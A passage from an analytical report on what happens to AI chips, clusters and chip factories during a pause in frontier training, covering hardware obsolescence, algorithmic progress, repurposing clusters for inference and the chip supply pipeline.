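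Very long training runs would also make more sense in that case, because waiting would no longer bring better chips. A cluster can do twice as much computation in an 18-month run as in a nine-month one. The possibility of better algorithms would still be a reason to wait.

### Three generations of Nvidia chips

The table compares chips Nvidia introduced in 2020, 2022 and 2025. The B300 is also the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems. The figures for speed, memory, links and power are rounded from Nvidia's published specifications. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar.

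| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 312 | 990 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit floating-point speed | No hardware support | 1,980 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point speed | No hardware support | No hardware support | 13,500 |
| Memory | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed, TB per second | 1.6 to 2.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Link speed to nearby GPUs, GB per second | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
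| GPUs in one fast-link group | Usually 8 | Usually 8 | 8, or 72 in a GB300 rack |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,100 to 1,400 W |
| Performance per dollar, H100 in late 2025 = 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 2.33 |

How far an old chip has fallen behind depends on the number format used for training. Using fewer bits per number saves time and memory but loses precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100. For a developer who has learned to train in 8-bit numbers, the ratio doubles to 6.3, because the A100 has no hardware for that format and has to train the same model in 16 bits.

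Something similar could happen to the H100. In the number formats the H100 supports, a B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast. At the prices Epoch AI uses, $26,000 for an H100 in 2025 and about $40,000 for a B300, a dollar spent on the B300 buys about 1.5 times as much 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figure is higher, at 2.33, because it counts the B300's 4-bit speed. So the H100 has fallen behind more slowly than P suggests, but it will fall behind abruptly if training moves to 4-bit numbers.

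That move has begun. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training much of the V4 models to work with 4-bit parameters in the later stages. According to the report, on existing hardware this saves memory but doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic, because the chips multiply these 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

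Engineers can make a new number format run on old chips, but the model runs more slowly. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes serving the smaller V4 model on four AMD MI250 accelerators, a 2021 design with no 4-bit hardware. Software had to unpack the 4-bit parameters each time the chips used them, which was one of the main reasons the model slowed down.

### Memory, links and power

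By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, not counting intermediate results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so training it would take about 26 TB. That is the memory of 320 H100s in 40 servers, or of about 90 B300s, which fill little more than one GB300 rack. A large cluster of old chips has far more than 26 TB in total, so memory doesn't rule out training the model on one. But the developer has to split the model into smaller pieces, and more data has to move over the slower links between servers.

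*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) gives an idea of how much the links matter. It simulated inference with the smaller V4 model on 192 hardware and network configurations. The simulated runs took 0.55 seconds on average, of which the GPUs spent only 0.024 seconds on arithmetic. Doubling the speed of every chip would have saved about 2% of the time. The slowest configuration took about 20 times as long as the fastest. These figures exaggerate the problem for a well-run cluster, because engineers would avoid the worst configurations and training can overlap some communication with arithmetic.

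Slow inference also slows training, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from those that score well. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, argues that racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs make it easy to run models with many trillions of parameters, and that most older hardware can't do this well. If so, an old cluster might manage the first stage of training such a model but struggle with the reinforcement learning.

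At a site with a fixed power supply, chips are best compared by how much work they do per watt. One gigawatt runs about 770,000 H100s, or enough GB300s to do the 16-bit work of 1.2 million H100s, so the newer chips do about 1.6 times as much per watt. The two designs are roughly three years apart, which makes the gain less than 20% a year, well below the 40% trend that Rahman found. The next generation may bring a bigger jump, as Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips will do 5.4 times as much per megawatt as Blackwell. Owners who had stored their H100s might then have no power left to run them, because newer chips would be using the site's supply.

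### When the software support ends

Nvidia GPUs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. In August 2025, Nvidia released CUDA 13.0, which dropped support for Volta chips such as the V100, then about eight years old. If Nvidia supports later chips for as long, the A100 will lose support around 2028 and the H100 around 2030.

A chip keeps working after it loses support. The owner can stay on CUDA 12, and Cao and colleagues were still serving language models on second-hand V100s in 2026. But running new training software on unsupported chips is harder, because developers test that software on current versions of CUDA, and new methods often come with code for the newest chips only. The owner has to rewrite that code or do without it.

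A big developer with its own engineers could probably cope without software support, since such companies already write much of their low-level code themselves, but a small company or a university might not. Support for an H100 is unlikely to end during a two-year pause that starts now. After a five-year pause, though, an owner might restart a cluster whose last compatible software was a year or more old.

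### How better algorithms help an old stock

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor a each year, then after t years a stock can train a model that would originally have needed

S(t) × a^t

times its capacity, where S(t) is the share of its chips that still work. Scher and Thiergart give an example with a at 3. If training some model took 10,000 H100s in 2022, it would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

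Better algorithms don't improve the stock's rank, because rivals can use them too. But they eventually let an old cluster train models that it couldn't train when it was new. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of a each year, a cluster with a tenth of the power needed today has to wait ln(10) / ln(a) years before it can train that model.

| Computing needed falls each year by a factor of | Gain after three years | Wait to make up a tenfold shortage |
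|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 1.3-fold | 26 years |
| 1.6 | 4-fold | 5 years |
| 3 | 27-fold | 2 years |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 1 year |
| 60 | 216,000-fold | 7 months |

Published estimates span this entire range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on how fast the price of running open models at a given level of performance fell after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

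Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate of 16 to 60, based on a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar method and got estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and describes the method as quite unreliable.

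Distillation accounts for part of the high figures. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes far less computing than training it from scratch. Most estimates leave out the computing used to train the large model. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of the computing. Distillation would be useful during a pause because the best existing models would still be available to learn from, but it wouldn't let an old cluster produce a model better than those.

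Better training data accounts for another part. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds data and model size fixed and finds that algorithms alone improve only about 1.6-fold a year.

### Do the gains need growing clusters?

Many algorithmic gains seem to grow with the size of the training run, which is a more serious problem for the owner of a fixed stock. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They also found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level, which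 took larger runs.

They conclude that two changes of this kind, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The industry discovered these methods years ago and got more out of them each year by building bigger clusters, but a cluster that never grows gets their benefit only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to such changes. The remaining 2.6-fold gain comes from changes that work at any scale and equals about 9% a year, the figure in the first row of the table above.

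Nine percent is probably too pessimistic for a stock of today's chips. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to runs many thousands of times larger. The experiments also left out most of the gains from better data and from the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred. Another discovery on the scale of the Transformer would also help a fixed cluster, especially a large one. Between 1.5-fold and 3-fold a year seems a reasonable guess for a large, fixed cluster.

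An interruption could slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances, which found that the biggest ones took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A pause that banned large experiments as well as large training runs would therefore slow progress, while a pause that allowed experiments might speed it up by freeing chips for them. If the chip supply failed, research would continue, but with a fixed stock of chips.

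Algorithms are a poor substitute for chips for a developer who wants the best model. Mertens and colleagues find that computing power explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the leading models. It matters less for weaker models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a modest score on a general-knowledge test fell 50-fold over the period they studied. They also found large differences in skill or luck. Even within a single company, the most efficient tenth of models used computing at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth.

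### Developers who trained on older chips

US export rules have kept many Chinese developers on older or weaker chips than their American rivals use, so their models are a test of how much such chips hold back training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with less than half the link speed. V3 has many sub-networks, called experts, spread over different servers. To work around the slower links, DeepSeek capped the number of servers that could work on any one token. According to the V4 report, the newer model no longer has this cap.

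In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Unemployment Labs tried to work out which chips other developers had used. A model's parameters start out as random numbers, and their exact values depend on the chip that generates them. Traces of these values survive training, so anyone can look for them in a published model. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

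The newest models with readable chip fingerprints from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun were all trained on Hopper chips, the H100's generation. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, says it trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, on Hopper H800s. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, which carries a Blackwell fingerprint, is about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on public tests of agent tasks. The fingerprints of related models suggest that both of those were probably trained on Hopper chips. If so, being a generation behind did little to lower these developers' scores on those tests.

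The fingerprints identify the chips that generated a model's starting values, which may not be the chips that trained it. They suggest that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all moved to Blackwell in 2026, although selling those chips to China requires a US licence and nobody has reported one. Developers would probably not seek out restricted chips if older ones were just as good.

V4-Pro is also a test of the frontier ratio. A common estimate of the computing in a training run is

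C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active for each token, which gives about 10^25 operations. That is 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. At k = 5, a model trained with a fiftieth of the computation should be almost two and a half years behind, but DeepSeek puts the actual gap to the best models at three to six months.

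The comparison makes V4-Pro look somewhat better than it is. DeepSeek's estimate is for reasoning tests, on which V4-Pro does relatively well, and the 2% excludes the later stages of training, which were very large for Grok 4. Even so, a model's capability clearly falls behind far more slowly than its training compute does relative to the largest run.

### Training on Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are new but slow, so they are a reasonable stand-in for old Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips with fast links, 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack.

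Developers have trained large models on such chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei trained its model on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached 30% of their theoretical speed, not far below the 35% that Unemployment Labs assumes for Blackwell. According to the paper, the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1.

In 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan went further, saying it had done all of LongCat-2.0's training on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia chips in the models that Meituan has published. LongCat-2.0's information page, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens, which makes the run about as big as V4-Pro's.

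The weak point of Huawei's Ascend chips is software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that a widely used program for running models supports only some of its features on Ascend, and that these vary from version to version. Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (June 2026) that Chinese chips did well at inference but still struggled with training. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, and to face higher costs when they can't. Developers using Ascend are in roughly the same position as someone restarting an old Nvidia cluster after its software support has ended, except that Huawei is still improving its software.

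Electricity is part of that penalty. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses older Ascend models and draws 170 megawatts to provide the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The same power could run GB300s with the capacity of about 200,000 H100s. Still, if all the site's chips could work on one job at 30% of their theoretical speed, they would finish a run the size of V4-Pro's in less than five days.

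DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report that the company will train its next model on Ascends. Huawei said its chips were used in training V4, but Quartz (2026) noted that nobody outside knew how much.

All these developers had leaders to follow. A company that can see what works at the frontier can skip most of the experiments the leader ran and learn from the leader's published methods and model outputs. After a pause that stopped everyone, the owner of old chips would at first have nobody to copy. Its models might then lag by more than the few months DeepSeek reports, until the owners of newer chips had trained better models for it to learn from.

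## Can a training cluster be moved to inference and back again?

An owner who has to stop training can switch the cluster to inference within weeks. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs and planned to hand it over within about two months. Switching back takes longer, mainly because of contracts. Either company can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice, but lenders often want GPU owners to sign up customers for five years. Inference customers could probably use most of the computing power that a halt to training would free, though at much lower prices.

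### Why inference can use chips that training has left

In inference, each user's request is a separate small job. The operator loads copies of the model onto groups of chips and sends each request to a copy with room for it. If one copy needs m chips and writes q tokens a second, then N chips write

(N / m) × q

tokens a second in total. An owner can therefore replace fast chips with a larger number of slow ones. Each reply still takes longer to write, which annoys a user who is waiting for it but hardly matters to a company that wants a million documents summarised overnight.

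Mixing chips of different speeds slows training more than inference, because in training no chip can start the next round until the slowest one finishes. Suppose half of a cluster's chips are H100s and half are B300s, which are about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. If every chip gets the same share of the work, the B300s spend more than half their time waiting, and the cluster trains at about 61% of the chips' combined speed. In inference, the B300s can run their own copies of the model at full speed.

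Distance between sites also matters less for inference than for training. A signal covers ten miles of optical fibre in under a tenth of a millisecond, a delay no user would notice. Chips that train together must exchange large amounts of data in every round, so a slow link between sites delays all of them.

Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX rented out, had these problems. It was the world's leading AI cluster in March 2025, when it belonged to xAI, which SpaceX has since bought. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX couldn't make the site work for its own Grok models. According to *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* (卜), a Chinese account of the same report, SpaceX had planned to train on three campuses at once, but Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two, its network was ageing, and it contained several generations of Nvidia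 chips. Anthropic uses the capacity mainly for inference, for which these problems are minor.

Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and they described difficulty joining the three sites, so Colossus 1 could presumably still train a smaller model by itself. SpaceX's own explanation, quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, is that it wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity". Both accounts may be true, since SpaceX had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2.

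### When the model doesn't fit

Old chips are a poor substitute for newer ones when the model is too large for their memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB even at only 4 bits each. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB, so one copy of the model must be split across two servers and send data over the slower links between them. The two servers then have 480 GB left for the data stored for each conversation (the KV cache), which limits how many users they can serve at once. A single eight-GPU B300 server has about 2,300 GB, enough to hold the model and about three times as much conversation data.

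The problem is worse with older chips. A server with eight 16 GB V100s has 128 GB of GPU memory, so V4-Pro would need seven such servers just to hold its parameters. V100s can still serve smaller models, but if customers come to expect trillion-parameter models, the market will shrink even for V100s that still work.

### Do old chips really find other work?

*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises a note from the investment research firm Alpine Macro, which argues that inference often doesn't require the latest hardware. According to the note, better software can also make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. Its main example is Google's old TPUs, which Goedecke also cites. These are reportedly fully used, but that could be true whether Google has many or few of them left, and whether they run language models or much smaller models.

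Rents are better evidence because customers actually pay them. In December 2025, A100s still rented for well above their running cost. Some customers may have been training small models, but they were clearly not training frontier models.

SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) lays out this idea as a six-year timetable, in which a GPU trains large models for two years, answers users in real time for the next two, and runs batch jobs that nobody is waiting for in the last two. The article gives no figures on how many GPUs follow this path, and it discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients. Colossus 1 roughly fits the timetable, since it went from leading cluster to rented inference site in 14 months.

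### From training to inference

Stopping a run is the quickest step. Developers already save the state of a run regularly in case it crashes. For a model the size of V4-Pro, the saved parameters and optimizer records would take up at most 26 TB, and saving them at an assumed 100 GB a second would take about four minutes. The developer would also need to keep the code, the settings and the order of the training data to continue the run exactly where it stopped.

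Engineers then divide the cluster into groups that each hold one copy of the model. At two servers per copy, 100,000 H100s can hold 6,250 copies of V4-Pro. The chips and cables can stay where they are, but a training site may lack fast internet connections, a system for distributing requests, or safeguards that keep customers' data separate. Adding these might take anywhere from days to a couple of months, depending on what the site already has.

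The software is easy to change if the developer already serves its models on the same type of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it was already familiar with the kind of GPUs SpaceX had. A company new to a type of chip might need months to adapt and test its software.

Finally, the chips need customers, and Anthropic already had more than it could serve. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been struggling to meet developers' needs and had strictly limited how much they could use its models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would get all of Colossus 1's capacity within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool for most paying subscribers. According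 to SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), capacity grows through May and June at a reduced fee. The full fee of $1.25 billion a month then runs until May 2029 and also covers some capacity at Colossus 2.

An owner without a customer waiting needs longer. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. According to Parekh, SpaceX was already offering them by late November for early 2027, at about $5 an hour against a market rate of $6.53. It was therefore seeking tenants at least a month ahead, at a discount of almost a quarter.

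### Getting the chips back

The owner's first obstacle is the contract. SpaceX's 90 days is short, and Elon Musk has reportedly said SpaceX might need to take the capacity back if computing became extremely scarce. An owner who borrowed against a five-year contract has much less freedom. The lender would also have to agree to ending the contract early, because the customer's promise to pay is most of the lender's security.

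An owner could try to buy the customer out. The customer would want at least enough to rent the same chips elsewhere:

compensation = (market rent − contract rent) × number of chips × hours left

Buying out a customer's contract is most expensive when many developers want to resume training at once, because they drive up the market rent. Suppose a customer has rented 10,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour and the contract has two years left. The compensation would be about $68 million at the October 2026 market rent of $2.74, and about $460 million if the rent rose to $5. In either case, the owner would also give up about $410 million in rent from the contract.

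A developer can take chips back from its own users without buying anyone out, but the users would notice. If Anthropic lost Colossus 1 and couldn't replace it, it might have to bring back the limits it lifted in May. Users who had built their work around the higher limits could move to a competitor, particularly one that hadn't moved its chips back to training.

The owner may also have come to depend on the rent. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), SpaceX gets more than half its revenue from these rentals, and Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft. Six months of Anthropic's fee comes to $7.5 billion, slightly more than Pilz and colleagues' estimate of what Colossus's hardware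 cost. This comparison makes the deal look more profitable than it is, because the fee also pays for electricity and for newer chips at the second site, but few owners would willingly give up that much income.

Next, the owner has to restore the training network. If the cables and switches are still in place, testing and repairs might take a few weeks. If the owner has moved servers to other sites or reused the switches, it would have to rebuild much of the cluster. SpaceX says it built the whole first Colossus site in 122 days, which is unusually fast for the industry. Four months is therefore a reasonable guess for a well-funded rebuild if parts are available, which they might not be in a supply shock.

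Skilled engineers may be harder to replace than network switches. Running a job on 100,000 chips takes engineers who can find a single faulty machine holding up the rest, and they learn this mostly by doing it. After a few idle months most of them would probably still be at the company, but after several years many would have left or lost practice. There seem to be no good data on how long it takes to rebuild such a team.

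The saved run may not be worth resuming. If better methods reduce the computing needed by a factor of three a year, a new run started after two years needs only a ninth of the computing of the old one. Starting again then takes less computing than finishing the old run, unless the old run was about 90% complete. If the yearly factor is 1.5, that threshold falls to about 56%.

| Step | Likely time | Basis |
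|---|---|---|
| Save and stop the run | Minutes to hours | Estimate |
| Divide the cluster and prepare it for customers | Days to two months | Estimate |
| Adapt the software | Days for a familiar chip, months for a new one | Estimate |
| Hand the chips to a customer that is ready for them | One to two months after signing | SpaceX's deal with Anthropic |
| Find a new customer | Weeks to months | Estimate, partly from SpaceX's H200s |
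| End the customer's contract | 90 days to five years | SpaceX's deal with Anthropic; usual terms of GPU loans |
| Restore the training network | Weeks if it is intact, four months or more if not | Estimate, partly from the construction of Colossus |
| Restore the training team | Weeks after a short pause, a year or more after a long one | Estimate |

Some of these steps can overlap. An owner with a 90-day contract could hire engineers and order parts during the notice period, then start training about four months after deciding to. With a five-year contract, the owner might have to wait until it ends.

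### How much computing would change jobs?

A slowdown does not have to stop all training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power and shift much of it away from making models more capable. Their definition of capabilities work includes training runs, experiments, data preparation and a company's use of its own models for such work.

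In the example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities. That appears to be 64% for research and development and 2% for customer requests that the company later trains on. Another 19% serves customers, 4% runs programs that check for misuse, 4% goes to other research, and 7% is idle because the chips are spares, out of order or newly delivered. After the shift, the share for capabilities falls to 20% and the share for customers rises to 51%. The rest, including idle chips, grows from 15% to 29%.

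These numbers are illustrative, but the starting point is fairly realistic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60% to 40%. If Anthropic had moved all of its research computing to inference, it would have had 2.5 times as much computing for its users. The company in Dean and Larsen's example gets almost the same increase while keeping a fifth of its computing for capabilities.

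Keeping that fifth would make it much easier to return to training, because the company would still have engineers who run training jobs and at least part of a working training network. But a limit on the share would still let the amount grow. If total computing power grew 3.3-fold, 20% of it would equal 66% of the original total.

Going back to the original split would cut customers' share from 51% to about 20%. This would hurt users unless the company had bought more chips or made its models run on less compute in the meantime.

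### Developers who sublet their servers

Some AI developers are already reselling computing power they don't need. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) summarises a December 2026 report by The Information, based on conversations with GPU brokers, that some AI startups had rented too many servers. One well-known startup had begun reselling capacity even though its main AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. One broker expected developers to rent out their GPUs whenever they weren't training a new model.

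If that became common, developers would regularly move chips out of training and back, using leases that end before the next run. But the account comes from unnamed brokers, who earn money when capacity changes hands, and it doesn't give the number of servers involved.

It also doesn't show that the world has too many chips. A few weeks earlier, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that rent servers and resell them as inference services were finding it harder to get enough capacity, and that some had started buying chips. McKay suggests that the problem may be how companies have divided up the chips rather than total demand, since price indexes showed fairly steady rents. But the indexes mostly cover specialist GPU clouds and could miss a surplus at the much larger hyperscalers.

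### Could inference absorb all of it?

The rent a paused developer could charge for its chips depends on how many developers stop. A company that paused alone could rent out its chips at close to the market price, because they would be a small part of the world's supply. If all five of the largest developers halted research and training, they would free up to a quarter of the world's AI computing power. That would increase the supply for everything else by up to a third. If only two thirds of the remaining computing power now does inference, moving all the freed chips to inference would increase its supply by up to half.

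Prices would have to fall to attract enough extra use. If the quantity that customers buy rises by ε percent for each small 1% fall in price, multiplying supply by m changes the price by a factor of

m^(−1/ε)

The table applies this to a one-third increase and to the 2.5-fold increase that Anthropic could have made in 2025. The second case is extreme for the whole market, since much of the world's computing power doesn't belong to frontier developers.

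| Response of demand, ε | Price change if supply grows by a third | Price change if supply grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −44% | −84% |
| 1 | −25% | −60% |
| 2 | −13% | −37% |

The evidence from 2026 suggests that ε is about 1 or a little lower. Token prices fell sharply, and Phillips reports that usage surged while spending growth slowed markedly. McKay cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Ramp, a business-payments company, indicating that total spending has stalled. ε is 1 if usage grows just enough to keep spending constant when prices fall. But better models and new products must have caused some of the growth in usage, so customers responded less to price alone. Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest.

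Most chips would still be worth running even after a large fall in price. If supply rose 2.5-fold and ε were 1, token prices would fall by 60%. If rents fell by the same proportion, an H100 would rent for about $1.10 an hour instead of $2.74, still above its running cost of perhaps 60 cents. An A100 would rent for 54 cents instead of $1.35, still above its running cost of about 40 cents. Both would be worth switching off only at ε = 0.5, and the price would stop falling as owners switched them off.

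But rents don't always follow token prices. Between late August and late November 2026, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% while rents for B200s rose by 48%, according to Parekh. A pause might itself also reduce demand, since use grows partly because each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

New chips would be the bigger problem for prices. Parekh reports that JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If training stopped but factories still delivered all of these chips, inference would have to absorb both the chips freed from training and the new ones that developers had meant to use for it. The oldest chips would then probably lose their customers first. If the factories stopped too, inference could absorb the freed chips much more easily.

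### Chips that earn are harder to recall

Revenue from inference can cover a chip's upkeep as well as its electricity. Even if rents fell by a quarter, 100,000 H100s would earn about $1.3 billion a year after running costs. Paying customers complain when a server fails, so the owner has a reason to repair it, keep spares and update its software. The owner has much less reason to do any of this for a cluster that is switched off. Working chips will wear out faster than stored ones, but at the Delta cluster's replacement rates, less than 1% would fail each year.

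But the owner who keeps chips in the best condition this way may be the least able to use them for training. A long contract makes it easier to borrow against the chips but prevents the owner from taking them back. Short contracts let the owner take them back sooner, but servers may sit empty if rents fall. A developer that expected a pause to end within a year or two might therefore rent out most of its chips on long contracts and its best-connected cluster on a contract it could end with 90 days' notice.

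Chips rented out on long contracts also add little to a hardware overhang at first, because developers can't move them to training right away. The rent could still help a developer buy newer chips, if factories were making them. The developer might then leave the old cluster with its customers and train on the new one, as SpaceX has done with Colossus 2.

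## What happens to chip factories and packaging lines when AI orders stop?

If all AI orders stopped tomorrow, new accelerators would probably keep coming off the line for about five months, because making one takes that long. Processor factories could use some of the freed capacity for phone and computer chips, and memory makers could return to ordinary memory, which is very scarce. Packaging lines would have hardly any other work. Restarting production would probably take six to nine months, and longer if other customers had taken the factory capacity.

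### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, first prints the processor on a silicon wafer, which takes three to four months. Taiwan's TSMC does this for nearly all the leading AI chips outside China.

Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the HBM. The memory maker prints memory dies on separate wafers, etches thousands of vertical holes through each die and fills them with metal. It then thins the dies and stacks eight, twelve or more of them. The whole process takes five to six months, so the memory maker usually has to start before TSMC does.

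Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and HBM stacks. In TSMC's CoWoS process, machines mount them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. Packaging and testing take another one to two months.

| Step | Time in production | What else the line can make | Switching to other products | Switching back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3–4 months | Phone, PC and server processors | Days if the other design is ready, months if it needs a different process | Days of work, but perhaps months of waiting for a free slot |
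| HBM | 5–6 months | Ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers | About three months until the first extra memory appears | Five to six months, plus customers' tests |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | Little besides AI chips | Mostly not possible | Weeks to months, if the owner has maintained the line |

These rough estimates assume the factory has room for the order. If it doesn't, waiting for capacity can add a lot of time. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports that lead times for some products exceed twelve months in some cases.

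### The chips already on the line

The number of unfinished chips in a steady production line is

N = Q × L

where Q is the number of chips finished each month and L is the number of months each one spends on the line. JPMorgan's estimate of 16.3 million AI chips shipped in 2026 works out at about 1.4 million a month. If each takes five months from processor wafer to finished accelerator, about 6.8 million are on the line at any time. The true number is probably higher now, because production has been growing.

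Nvidia's accounts suggest a pipeline of similar length. In July 2026 it held $31.6 billion of inventory, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). The products it sold in the previous three months had cost it $24.1 billion, so the inventory would last about 119 days at that rate. Some of it was probably for Vera Rubin, the new generation Nvidia was about to start shipping.

Nvidia would have good reason to finish most of these chips, even in a slump. Its products cost about a quarter of their selling price to make, so the price could fall by almost 75% before a new chip failed to cover its production cost. The price could fall even further before a half-finished chip was no longer worth completing, because Nvidia has already spent some of the money.

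A company would stop halfway through production mainly if the remaining parts were worth more elsewhere. It can store unpackaged processor dies cheaply and sell or reuse the HBM that would have gone beside them. In a short pause, it could also still finish the chips later, since packaging the stored dies takes only a month or two.

A safety pause that stopped training but not chip production would therefore start with several million extra accelerators on the way, whatever happened to later orders. Most could be used for inference, but all of them would add to the stock that developers could use for training after the pause.

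### Can phones fill the processor fabs?

A fab can switch to a different customer's chip in the same process by using another set of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, without changing its machines. If a phone company already has a design in production, TSMC can start extra wafers for it within days. A new design would take a year or more.

TSMC can also move between processes, though more slowly. In 2024 it told investors that it was converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, because the two processes share many tools.

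Orders for other chips would probably not fill all the production lines freed by a halt in AI orders. TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, while smartphones brought in a little under 30%. Revenue from phone chips would have to grow by about 60% to replace the accelerators without help from other products, and the accelerators' share has probably risen since then. The most expensive phones are also moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, so the freed lines would use an older process than the makers of those phones want. Cheaper phones, PCs and ordinary servers would take some of the wafers.

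A partial fall in AI orders would be much easier to absorb. Demand for phone chips might even rise, because a shortage of affordable memory is currently reducing phone sales.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Other buyers would respond most strongly to freed memory capacity. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026), the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It expects 180 million phones under $200 to be sold in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

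The shortage has hurt even Nvidia, which reported in August that high memory prices had slowed its sales of chips for consumer PCs.

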